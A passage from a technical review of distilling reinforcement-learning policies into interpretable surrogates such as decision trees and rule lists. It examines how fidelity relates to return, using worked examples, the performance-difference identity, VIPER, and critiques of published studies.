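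A tree that perfectly copied the most probable actions in miner would therefore describe a very bad player, even if the network in service samples its actions and plays well. Researchers often let their software determine whether an agent samples its actions or takes the most probable one. Keshari found eleven published ProcGen codebases that test agents on new levels. All eleven sampled actions for at least some of their agents, but nine did so without an explicit setting at the point of evaluation. The choice can also change the result of a comparison between agents. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) compares two versions of a game-playing agent. When both took the most probable action, one version led in Q\*bert and the other in Seaquest, but they tied in both games when they sampled their actions.

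When the network acts randomly, counting matching actions can also score a flawed copy above a perfect one. Suppose that in some state the network goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A tree that always goes left matches the network's action 60% of the time. A perfect copy, which makes its own random choice with the same probabilities, matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

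Researchers who want to copy a random policy therefore compare probabilities, often using the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a). The order of the two policies determines the target. Czarnecki and colleagues show that minimizing H(π_B, π_W) leads the surrogate to reproduce the network's probabilities, while minimizing H(π_W, π_B) leads it to put all its probability on the network's most probable action. In the 60/40 state, using natural logarithms, H(π_W, π_B) is 0.67 for the perfect copy and 0.51 for the tree that always goes left. With a finite set of actions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, H(p, q) − H(p, p), removes the problem because it is zero only when the probabilities are equal.

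Action labels can also be misleading. ProcGen offers 15 actions in every game, but Keshari found that only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects, depending on the game. In miner, three of the labels move the player left. A fidelity score based on matching labels would record a disagreement if the agent chose one of those three and the copy chose another, even though the effect is the same.

A surrogate meant to explain the network should have as its target the policy the network will follow when deployed. If the surrogate is meant to replace the network, which policy it learns from doesn't matter as long as it ends up with a good return.

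### Six measures on one chain

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example in which higher fidelity goes with lower return. An agent starts at position 0 on a chain numbered from −k to k and can move one position left or right at each step. An episode lasts at most T = 3(k + 1) steps. At position −(k − 1), one short of the left end, the agent can also move down to a prize worth T. Reaching the right end earns T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. Everything else earns nothing, and the episode ends early if the agent collects a prize or tries an impossible move.

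With k = 9, T = 30 and α = 0.5, the teacher walks left from 0 to −8, goes down, and earns 30. It would also head left from any position right of 0, except position 9, where the only move is to exit. Suppose there are only two surrogates to choose from, and each can take only one action.

- "Left" walks from 0 to −9, falls off the end and earns 0. It visits ten positions and disagrees with the teacher at only one, position −8, where the teacher goes down.
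- "Right" walks from 0 to 9 and earns 29.5. It also visits ten positions, and it disagrees with the teacher at nine of them, all except position 9.

We calculate F_B over the nine positions where the teacher makes a choice, 0 to −8. "Left" matches the teacher at eight of these and "right" at none. For occupancy, each of the three agents takes ten steps, counting the teacher's step at the prize. "Left" shares eight of its ten state-action pairs with the teacher, so its divergence is 0.2. "Right" shares none, so its divergence is 1, the maximum. F_interesting could, for example, cover only position −8, where the teacher turns off the leftward path.

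| Measure | "Left" | "Right" | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity over the teacher's states (F_B) | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | "Left" |
| Fidelity over the surrogate's states (F_W) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | "Left" |
| Fidelity at position −8 only (F_interesting) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Tie |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 | "Right" |
| Distance from the teacher's return | 30 | 0.5 | "Right" |
| Occupancy divergence | 0.2 | 1 | "Left" |

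(The proof by Bastani and colleagues puts the disagreement rates at 1/T and 1 − 1/T, or 1/30 and 29/30. It averages over all 30 steps, and in effect counts the idle steps after the end of the episode as agreement for "left" and as disagreement for "right". The ranking is the same.)

A longer chain makes the contrast more extreme. With k = 99 and T = 300, "left" agrees with the teacher at 99 of the 100 positions it visits and earns nothing, while "right" agrees at one in 100 and earns 299.5.

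The disagreements differ in how much reward they lose. The first eight wrong steps that "right" takes lose nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time. Only its last step, from 8 to 9, loses reward, and the loss is 0.5. The single mistake that "left" makes loses the full 30. Bastani and colleagues use the example to argue for a loss that penalizes each action by the future reward it gives up, and "right" ranks higher under this loss. VIPER's weights are a rougher version of the same idea, since they depend on the worst action available in a state rather than on the one the surrogate takes. They would not help on this chain, because at every position from 0 to −8 some action ends the episode with nothing. All nine positions therefore get the same weight, and "left" still matches the teacher on eight ninths of the total.

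"Right" is the better choice for anyone who needs an agent to run. For someone studying the teacher, "left" is the closer copy by most measures, but it omits the turn at −8, which is why the teacher goes left. A reader of "always go left" would expect the teacher to walk off the end of the chain and earn nothing. Of the six measures, the two based on return show that "left" has a serious flaw, but only the check at position −8 shows where it is.

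The chain also shows the gap in the occupancy argument. A third surrogate could copy the teacher from 0 to −8 but go right from positions 1 to 8. Starting from 0, it never reaches those positions, so its occupancy is identical to the teacher's, its return is 30, and both F_B and F_W are perfect. If both agents start at position 3 instead, the teacher goes left for the prize of 30 and the copy goes right for 29.5.

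## What fidelity and performance reveal about each other

On the chain, the more faithful surrogate earned no reward, while the less faithful one came within half a point of the teacher. Fidelity still constrains return. A tree that takes the network's action in every state the network visits must have the same expected return as the network. A tree that agrees in nearly all of those states can lose only a limited amount of return, but that limit is often too high to rule anything out. Equal returns, however, are compatible with any fidelity from 0% to 100%.

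If the tree agrees perfectly with the network, it performs equally well. The tree starts where the network starts and takes the same action, so the next state has the same probabilities, and so on until the episode ends. It never reaches a state where it would act differently. When agreement is less than perfect, we need to know how much each disagreement reduces performance.

### The performance-difference identity

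As before, V_W(s) is the return that the tree can expect from state s onwards. Let Q_W(s, a) be the return it can expect if someone else picks action a for one step and the tree then takes over. The difference is the advantage of action a:

A_W(s, a) = Q_W(s, a) − V_W(s)

The advantage of action a measures how much the tree would gain if that one action were chosen for it. The advantage is zero if the tree would have taken a anyway.

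Now imagine an episode in which the network drives for the first k steps and the tree drives the rest. With k = 0, the expected return is the tree's own, J_W. As k grows, it approaches the network's, J_B. Raising k by one hands a single extra action to the network, and this changes the expected return by the average advantage of that action, discounted by γᵏ. Adding up all these changes takes us from J_W to J_B. To write the sum as an average over states, we use a version of the network's state distribution in which later steps count less:

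d_B(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the state at step t is s, with π_B in control)

The result is

J_B − J_W = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d_B(s) · A_W(s, π_B(s))

This is the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies it to readable copies of neural networks. States where the tree and the network agree add nothing to the sum, because the advantage there is zero. Each remaining state counts according to how often the network visits it and how much the tree loses by acting differently. The loss is negative when the tree's action is better.

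The identity also holds with the two policies exchanged. It then averages over the tree's states, and each disagreement contributes the return lost by taking one wrong action and following the network from then on. This loss is at most u, the quantity in the guarantee for DAgger. A tree with perfect F_W therefore matches the network's return, as does one with perfect F_B.

### What 99% agreement guarantees

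Suppose no single reward is larger than Rmax in either direction. Every return then lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so no advantage can exceed 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Let ε be the share of the network's states, weighted by d_B, in which the tree disagrees. If we assume the largest possible advantage at every disagreement, the identity gives

|J_B − J_W| ≤ 2 · Rmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

The square arises for the same reason as in the T²ε of Ross and colleagues, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

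If Rmax = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the tree agrees with the network in 99% of states, and the bound on the difference in their returns is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200. But returns in this setting range from −100 to 100, so any two policies differ by at most 200, however often they agree. The bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 point only if the tree disagrees with the network in no more than one state in 20,000.

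Large losses can occur at 99% agreement. Suppose the network earns 1 at every step forever, for a return of 100. At each step there is a 1% chance that the state is a fork, where the network turns left and keeps earning 1. The tree copies the network except at forks, where it turns right and earns −1 at every step from then on. Its expected return is about −0.5, a loss of 100.5. This is half of what the bound allows, because the advantage of turning left at a fork is 100.5 rather than the worst-case 200.

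Even a perfect test score doesn't rule out a loss in performance. If a tree matches the network in all of 10,000 states drawn independently from d_B, we can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, with the same Rmax and γ, the bound still allows a gap of 6 points.

### Counting what each disagreement costs

The bound is loose because it charges every disagreement the maximum. Garrido-Merchán replaces the maximum with the actual advantage in each state and calls the result an advantage-gap certificate:

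|J_B − J_W| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d_B(s) · |A_W(s, π_B(s))|

where the sum runs over the states in which the two policies disagree. A disagreement between two almost equally good actions now adds almost nothing.

He tested the certificate in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step, and γ is 0.99. There are 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate everything exactly. He trained 15 networks until they nearly always succeeded and copied each one into a short ordered list of rules. On average, the rules differed from the network in 5% of its states. The worst-case bound was about 994, although no two returns in this task can differ by more than about 2. The certificate and the actual gap were both 0.073.

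The certificate matched the gap exactly because, in all 15 cases, the rules never lost reward by departing from the network. Every advantage was zero or negative, so taking absolute values changed only the sign of the total, and the 0.073 is the amount by which the rules beat the network. When Garrido-Merchán stopped the networks' training early, the rules disagreed with them in 29% of states. Some disagreements helped and others hurt, so they partly canceled out in the return but not in the certificate, which averaged 0.739 compared with an actual gap of 0.366.

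The certificate is seriously limited as a guarantee because calculating it requires a complete model of the environment and the tree's exact value in each state. Anyone who has these can calculate both returns directly and doesn't need a bound on the difference. The individual terms of the sum are more useful because they show which disagreements contribute most to the difference in return. If the tree is meant to replace the network, these terms identify what to repair. They can mislead if the tree is meant to explain the network, since it may still misdescribe the network where a disagreement has no effect on return.

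The certificate also assumes that the network always takes its most probable action, so it does not cover a network that samples its actions when deployed.

### Equal returns and different behavior

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with an identical exit at each end. If the network always moves the agent left and the tree always moves it right, they earn the same return but choose different actions in every state.

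Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, give a more realistic example. They trained a network on a version of cart-pole that allows any force from −3 to 3 and gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, for at most 1,000 steps. They then fitted a decision tree that uses at most seven tests per decision. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording its choices, so that the tree's training data would include examples of the network recovering from trouble. They also gave the tree an extra input that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity, because a tree that tests one number at a time cannot easily relate the two.

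The network scored 1,000 in every test episode, and the tree did the same in its 50. When both received the same recorded states, the tree's forces followed the network's closely. But when each controlled the cart, the network held the pole nearly upright with small, smooth corrections, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of its push and the pole swung from side to side. A tree can output only as many different forces as it has leaves, so it could not reproduce the network's fine adjustments. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the switching could wear out real hardware, which the reward does not measure.

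The paper reports swings of about ±0.5 radians (29 degrees) but also describes them as within the failure limit of ±0.209 radians (12 degrees). If every episode lasted 1,000 steps under that limit, the swings must have been smaller than reported.

A difference in return between a tree and its teacher is more informative about fidelity than a match. Ringer and Tokic report that most of their trees scored about as well as their teachers, which leaves open how closely the trees copied them. On two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the trees scored much lower, so they cannot be perfect copies. They probably scored lower because 1,024 leaves were too few.

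Bewley says that we should not evaluate a tree trained for fidelity by its return at all, and calls this "the wrong perspective". That is right as a rule for choosing between trees, but a difference in return can still expose a bad copy. It is a weak test, though. Turning the bound around gives

ε ≥ (1 − γ)² · |J_B − J_W| / (2 · Rmax)

With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, a performance gap of 50 points proves only that the tree differs from the model in at least one state in 400.

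### Why a correlation can mislead

A researcher with many surrogates can check whether the more faithful ones also perform better. A correlation does not by itself show that closer copying improves or harms performance, because it can have other causes.

Tree size can affect both fidelity and performance, because extra leaves can help a tree copy the network and do the task. Suppose ten small trees agree with the network in about 75% of states and score about 100, while ten large trees agree in about 95% and score about 400. Fidelity and score are strongly correlated across all twenty, even if the more faithful trees within each group score no better than the rest. But greater size doesn't always raise both. In Garrido-Merchán's lunar-landing task, more detailed rule lists trained only on the network's own flights agreed with it more often but still crashed.

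A ceiling on the return can hide a real relationship between fidelity and performance. If most surrogates reach the maximum, as the pendulum tree did, their returns are equal even when their fidelity differs. The correlation then depends on the few surrogates that fall short.

When a teacher is near-optimal, other models can agree with it because they perform well, without copying it. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three independently trained classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, so agreement rises with accuracy. The effect is probably weaker for agents, because several actions may be equally good. With a poor teacher, the correlation between agreement and performance can turn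 negative, since a surrogate has to disagree with the teacher to do better.

Researchers can separate these causes with the right comparisons:

- To remove the effect of size, compare surrogates with the same number of leaves.
- To avoid the ceiling, make the task hard enough that even the best surrogates fall short of the maximum score.
- To separate copying from shared competence, use the control that Stanton and colleagues propose. Train another student in exactly the same way, but from a different teacher, and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence of copying.
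- Repeat the experiment with a deliberately weak teacher. A perfect copy earns exactly what its teacher earns, so if the more faithful trees score well above the teacher, something other than copying must be raising their scores.

### Students the same size as their teachers

Stanton and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other neural networks, so their students are not white boxes. In their main experiment, though, the teacher and student were the same size. Both had the same architecture and sorted images into 100 classes, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. As the researchers added more artificially generated images to the training data, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, so copying it more closely removed that advantage. When the teacher was instead a group of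 three such networks, which was more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

They found a similar pattern when they replaced a single teacher with a group in a task that involved sorting film reviews into positive and negative:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

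With two classes, the earlier formula for c gives the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrected. This was about 35% when the teacher was the single network and 23% when it was the group. The group's student was both more accurate and more faithful, but much of this is because the group was a better teacher.

In the image experiments, control students trained by an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Most of the agreement therefore came from learning the same task, but anyone relying on the fidelity score alone would have attributed it to copying.

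### Rank correlations in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a relationship between fidelity and performance in language models. Their student models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and learned from larger teachers of up to 14 billion, by three methods. They tested the models on 19 sets of tasks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning and following instructions, and measured agreement as the share of questions on which student and teacher gave the same final answer.

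Ramesh and colleagues report Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between agreement and what they call "student performance" was −0.63 on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems, and −0.37 on SVAMP, another set of word problems. Both were statistically significant. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.09 on the other four mathematics sets and from −0.32 to 0.21 on the eight commonsense sets, none of them significant. The researchers suggest that effective students depart from the teacher's outputs instead of mimicking them.

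The negative figures probably have a simpler explanation. When Ramesh and colleagues correlate "student performance" with model size, they describe performance as improvement due to distillation. It must mean improvement there, because the correlation on MultiArith is −0.83 even though the larger students were more accurate. If "performance" also means improvement when they compare it with agreement, model size alone could produce a negative correlation.

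We can check this with two of their students that learned from the 14-billion-parameter teacher by the same method. The teacher solved 96.2% of the MultiArith problems. Distillation raised the smallest student's accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter student from 96.8% to 97.2%. By the bounds for prediction, the smallest student can agree with the teacher on at most 91.0% of problems, while the larger one must agree on at least 93.3%. So the student that improved more must agree with the teacher less. The larger student improved less partly because it had almost no room to improve.

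Comparisons between students of the same size suggest the opposite. The smallest student gave the same answer as the 14-billion-parameter model on 73.7% of MultiArith problems without a teacher and 84.7% with distillation, which also raised its accuracy. This isn't evidence that copying itself helped, because a student that gets better at arithmetic for any reason will agree more often with a teacher that is right 96% of the time. A student trained by an unrelated teacher would have been a useful control.

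Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much the student's written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. The correlations between overlap and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.30, and none was significant. In one of their examples, a student followed the teacher's steps closely but calculated 28 × 4 as 56, so it had a high overlap and a wrong answer.

### Two Atari games

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, report one surrogate with high fidelity that played badly and another with low fidelity that played well. They trained networks with three learning algorithms on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and reduced each screen to 16 numbers. They estimated how much each number contributed to the network's choices, and used these estimates to find states on the boundary between one action and another, 36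 for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner. They labeled each state with the network's action, then fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the labeled states as surrogates.

In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with its teacher in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with its teacher in only 54.7% of states and played slightly better. Qian and Zhao conclude that high fidelity does not necessarily imply strong performance, and the MsPacman result is enough to support this.

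But we can't tell from these two results whether lower fidelity helps, because the two surrogates differ in almost everything else. They come from different games, copy networks trained by different algorithms, and are different types of model. MsPacman has 9 actions and RoadRunner has 18, so the same fidelity percentage does not mean the same thing in both. A fair test would compare many trees of one size, all copied from the same network in the same game.

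It would also need a baseline for fidelity, such as the score of a surrogate that always picks the network's most frequent action. *ReShap* (2026) measures how often surrogates agree with networks in the same two games. For one of the three learning algorithms, the recorded games contained only one action, so it was impossible to fit a logistic regression. A surrogate that always output that action would have scored 100% on those recordings without using any information from the screen.

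## Studies that trained for one purpose and judged by another

Bewley complains that researchers who copy agents often train the surrogate on one measure and then judge it by another. He gives four examples, one of which is his own work. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) copied a network that plays a Mario game. Nageshrao and colleagues, also in 2019, copied a controller that makes a car follow the one in front. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, copied the drivers in a traffic simulator. The fourth example is VIPER, the method by Bastani and colleagues. Bewley describes the four studies like this:

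| Study | Trained for | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Coppens and colleagues (Mario) | Agreement on the network's states (F_B) | Reward in the game |
| Nageshrao and colleagues (car following) | Agreement on the controller's states (F_B) | Similarity of the actions over time |
| Bewley and colleagues (traffic) | Agreement on the controllers' states (F_B) | Frequency of crashes |
| Bastani and colleagues (VIPER) | Agreement on the tree's states (F_W) | Return, and proofs about the network |

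Training on one measure and judging by another can be reasonable. Return is hard to optimize directly with a decision tree, so a team that wants a good controller can train the tree to imitate a network and then measure the tree's return. This is sound if the score suits the tree's purpose and the conclusions are about the model the researchers tested. VIPER meets both conditions, and Bewley is wrong about what Bastani and colleagues proved. His other three complaints are fairer, but the evidence for them is weaker than he suggests.

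### Mario and car following

Coppens and colleagues used soft decision trees to explain policies learned through reinforcement learning, with the stated goal of making them more interpretable. An ordinary decision tree sends each input down one path, while each node in a soft tree applies a learned filter to the whole input and turns the result into a probability of going left or right. They inspected the filters to see which features of the game led to which actions, and called their results preliminary. Inspecting the filters is a sensible way to study the policy network if the tree is a good copy of it.

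According to Bewley, the trees were fitted to the network's choices in its own games, then judged by the average reward they earned. The reward leveled off about 30% below the network's and did not improve when tree depth went from 6 to 7, which doubles the number of leaves from 64 to 128. Bewley thinks this clearly illustrates the difference between optimizing for fidelity and optimizing for return. It would if the deeper tree copied the network more closely, but if fidelity also leveled off, the extra layer was useless by both measures.

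Garrido-Merchán measured both agreement with the network and score on cart-pole, where the network scored about 490. A list of nine rules agreed with the network in about 90% of held-out states but scored about 210. With about 120 rules, agreement was above 95% and the score was about 480. Performance improved with agreement, but 90% agreement was not enough for this task.

The Mario trees' low reward is still useful to someone who wants an explanation. By the performance-difference identity, a tree that earns 30% less reward than the network must act differently in some states the network visits, so the tree's filters can't fully describe the network.

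Explanations of this kind also have a consistency problem. *CDT* (2020), which proposes a more compact alternative to soft trees, concludes that inherent instability limits how well a tree trained to imitate a policy can explain it. If repeated training runs produce trees with different filters, we can't tell which filters describe the network.

In later work, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) distilled policies into rules and then refined the rules according to their performance in the environment. The distilled rules can help explain the original policy. Refining them moves them toward replacing it, and a reader can no longer assume that a given rule came from the policy.

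Bewley reports that the surrogate in the car-following study was a set of Takagi-Sugeno rules. Each rule has a graded condition, such as "the gap is short", and a formula for the output. The surrogate blends the formulas according to how well each condition fits. Nageshrao and colleagues trained the rules to match the original controller on the original controller's own states, then visually compared the two controllers' actions at each point in time.

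Bewley calls this comparison misleading, because the two controllers will eventually be in different states. Suppose the rules accelerate a little too gently at the start but otherwise match the original controller. The car then reaches each later situation half a second late, and the two graphs differ at almost every moment, even though the rules would choose the same action as the original controller in almost every state. Similar graphs can also be misleading, because any controller that avoids a collision has to brake at about the same time when the car in front brakes, whatever rule it follows. The graphs are a reasonable first check on whether the rules drive the car acceptably, but they are weak evidence that the rules explain the original controller.

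Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Nageshrao, later made the distinction explicit by measuring how well trees do on recorded states ("open-loop" performance) separately from how well they do when in control ("closed-loop" performance). They found rules with one to four nonlinear terms that performed on par with the network in closed loop. They suggested replacing such networks with rules, which fits the closed-loop score because it measures how well the rules do the network's job.

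### Traffic

The traffic study also had an explanatory aim, to reverse-engineer the policies of black-box agents. In the simulator, 11 cars share a policy that chooses among five levels of acceleration. Bewley and colleagues copied two hand-written controllers rather than a neural network. One was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves and six inputs, so a tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other took more nearby cars into account and included a feedback formula that no finite tree can reproduce.

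The learner had no information about which inputs the controllers used, so it had to select from 308 candidates, such as the distance to the next junction or the difference in speed from the car ahead. The researchers fitted a large tree to 125,000 recorded decisions and pruned it in stages. Even the smallest trees agreed with their targets in more than 90% of held-out cases on average. For the second controller, agreement levelled off at about 97.5%.

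The study therefore reported fidelity, the right score for its aim. As a second score, the researchers let the trees drive and recorded the time between failures, meaning collisions or traffic coming to a standstill. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that a tree with fewer leaves might change its acceleration less often and drive more smoothly.

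In his critique, Bewley says that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, although the largest had over 99.9% accuracy on unseen data. He takes this as evidence that accuracy does not correspond to crash avoidance. But failures were very rare. For the first controller, the trees averaged one or two failures over 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If that is an average over the five test tracks, "twice as good" could mean about five failures in total instead of ten, a difference that can easily be due to chance.

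The study's failure rate is better evidence for Bewley's general point. Eleven cars make 11,000 decisions in a full episode. If a tree disagrees with its target in 0.1% of them, it disagrees about 11 times per episode, or 1,100 times over 100 episodes. Only one or two episodes ended in failure, so the failure rate depends on a very small fraction of the disagreements, and that fraction has almost no effect on the agreement score.

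A perfect copy of the controller would fail as often as the controller does, so a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily make a tree a better explanation. The trees' failure rate is informative only if we compare it with the controller's.

Hand-written targets also allow a much better test because their true rules are known in advance, unlike those of a neural network. The researchers could therefore check whether a tree used the same rules as the 39-leaf original. They did part of this check by training another tree on only the six correct inputs. Down to the second level of pruning, its agreement was within 0.25 percentage points of that of trees that had to choose from all 308 inputs. This shows that the trees could predict the controller without being told which inputs it used, but not that they chose the same ones, since other inputs might predict its actions just as well. Bewley and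 colleagues left the use of the trees for explanation to follow-up work.

### How VIPER chooses what to copy

VIPER keeps DAgger's cycle, in which the tree takes control and the teacher labels the states it reaches, but changes how much each state counts. Before fitting each tree with CART, it draws a new training table from all the recorded rows, choosing rows more often if a mistake in that state could be expensive. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this with 10 episodes in each. The weight of a state is

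w(s) = V_B(s) − minₐ Q_B(s, a)

where V_B(s) is the return that the teacher expects from state s, and Q_B(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a once and the teacher then takes over. Suppose the teacher expects 200 from each of two states in cart-pole. In the first, the pole is upright and even the worse push leaves an expected return of 198, so the weight is 2. In the second, the pole is tipping and the wrong push leaves only 20, so the weight is 180. The algorithm draws the second state 90 times as often, and a small tree will use its few questions to get that state right.

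These weights require a teacher that estimates returns. For networks that output only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. A state then gets a large weight if the network assigns some action a very low probability. This is a rough substitute, because a network can give one action nearly all the probability in a state where the choice of action barely affects the return.

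Weighting mistakes by how much return they lose makes sense because, by the performance-difference identity with the two policies exchanged, the tree's shortfall in return is the average total of V_B(s) − Q_B(s, π_W(s)) over its own episodes. VIPER weights each state by the largest value this difference can take there. With a convex loss, the tree's shortfall is at most roughly Tε, where ε is the weighted error. This ε includes the factor u that is separate in DAgger's bound, the most return that one wrong action can lose. The bound is therefore better only if the tree chooses the right actions in the states where mistakes lose the most return.

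VIPER's training target is closer to return than F_W is. Bewley gives F_W as VIPER's target, but it is DAgger's. The paper compares VIPER with DAgger, although Bewley says it shows an improvement over optimizing F_B. DAgger also learns from the tree's states, so the comparison tests the weights rather than the choice of states. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 out of 21 at Pong, while DAgger needed 3,459.

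VIPER's weights don't fully solve the problem of training by imitation. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) tests VIPER on a driving task with potholes, using trees of limited depth. When a tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes in the other lanes, a method that trains trees directly on reward learned to use the first lane. VIPER kept imitating an expert whose policy the tree could not represent, and earned less. Its weights are computed as if the teacher takes over after each mistake, so a plan that depends on skillful driving later looks good even when the tree can't carry it out. Anyone who wants a very small controller should compare VIPER with direct training on reward.

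### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Bastani and colleagues wanted policies whose safety can be checked efficiently. Because they planned to run the trees, return is the right score. The trees did well, and even the 9,757-node tree for the half-cheetah robot earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Each of the proofs is about a tree, but Bewley objects that the tree was analyzed "to prove stability and robustness properties of the black box itself". He doubts the result because the tree learned from different states than the network encounters.

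One proof concerned a version of cart-pole in which the cart moves right while balancing the pole. VIPER's tree for this task has one question and two leaves, and it keeps the pole up for all 200 steps. Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays above a given height. The proof covers only the first ten steps, uses a linear approximation of the physics, and applies only to this tree. The network has a hidden layer and can respond to all four inputs in combination, so the fact that one question is enough to balance the pole reveals much more about the task than about the network.

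Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. The network and a 31-node tree both averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 games. The tree would provably never lose if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returned there within 40 steps, since the same argument would then apply again. But Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the tree's paddle moves back and forth and misses it.

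The problem could be fixed either by adding a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action in the problem region, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues say that the original network did not have the counterexample, but that they can't know whether it has others. Bewley attributes the opposite claim to them. The case also illustrates the risk of reading a tree as an explanation without checking. An analyst who found the flaw in the tree might have warned users about an error the network doesn't make. After the repair, the same analyst might have declared the network safe, with no better justification.

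For the full version of Pong, the study measured the tree's robustness, meaning how far all of a state's numbers can shift before the tree changes its action. The tree reads seven numbers, such as the position of the ball, but the teacher reads images, so this result can't apply directly to the teacher. The study also ran a verification tool for neural networks on a different network trained on the same seven numbers, but only to compare speed. Computing the tree's robustness took under 2.9 seconds for each state. The tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

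The work on stability is the clearest sign that the researchers wanted a replacement for the network. When they found that neither the cart-pole network nor its tree was stable, they switched to a different teacher, the iterative linear quadratic regulator. This classical control method calculates its actions from a model of the physics and comes with stability guarantees. They fitted a new three-node tree to it, with a formula at each leaf, and proved that this tree is stable when every number in the state is within 0.03 of its target. Someone building a controller can choose a better teacher, but someone explaining a network has to keep that network as the teacher because it is what they want to explain.

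Bewley's warning does apply to anyone who wants to transfer such a proof to the network. The transfer is valid if the network takes the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach from the proof's starting states, because both then produce the same runs. But checking this over a continuous range of states means verifying the network, and Bastani and colleagues used trees because that is difficult. A high agreement score on a sample isn't enough, since a single missed ball refutes "never loses". Farooq and Iqbal, whose drone study applies results from trees to networks, simulated the networks as a check.

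### Power-grid control

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) asked whether small tree-based models could replace a neural network without losing performance. Their simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 transmission lines. The controller has 219 possible actions, which change how equipment is connected to redirect power away from overloaded lines. An episode lasts at most 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks, and ends early if the grid fails.

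They recorded the network only in stressed states, where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each of these, they drew three actions at random from the network's probabilities and used them as labels. They then trained two students on the table, a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees. The results on 100 new episodes were:

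| Controller | Matches the network's top action | Average reward | Episodes lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | n/a | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |
| No action | n/a | 1,821 | 3 |

Both students earned about 23% more reward than the network, mostly because they kept the grid running longer. The difference in average reward is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation between episodes. The forest matched the network much less often than the tree did, but this made almost no difference to the reward.

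This is a good result if the goal is to replace the network. The tree did better than the network as tested, and the forest's 190,628 nodes brought no benefit, so Dmitruka and Freivalds sensibly prefer the tree. In one episode, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and they want separate safety checks before anyone deploys it.

The tree is much weaker as an explanation of the network. It matches the network's action 78.3% of the time, but one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives action 147, which reconfigures one substation. If that leaf covers a similar share of the test states, the other leaves can contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement, and a surrogate that always picks action 147 would match the network at least 67.9% of the time, more than the forest does. The tree's action was also among the network's three most probable in 99.9% of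 states, but this is less impressive if action 147 is nearly always one of the three.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also compared which inputs the models use by measuring permutation importance, which is how much worse a model's output gets when the values of an input are shuffled. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and most of all on the load on line 11. The tree relied mainly on bus topology, which is how equipment is connected to the busbars (shared connection points within a substation).

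They write that this is not necessarily a flaw, since grid operators think about switching in terms of connections. That is a fair defense of the tree as a controller, but it is a serious flaw in an explanation of the network, because the tree gives an operator the wrong reasons for the network's decisions. The measurement is somewhat uncertain, since line loads depend on how the grid is connected and permutation importance is hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. The training data may also have contributed, because every recorded state had a heavily loaded line, which gave the tree less variation in load to learn from.

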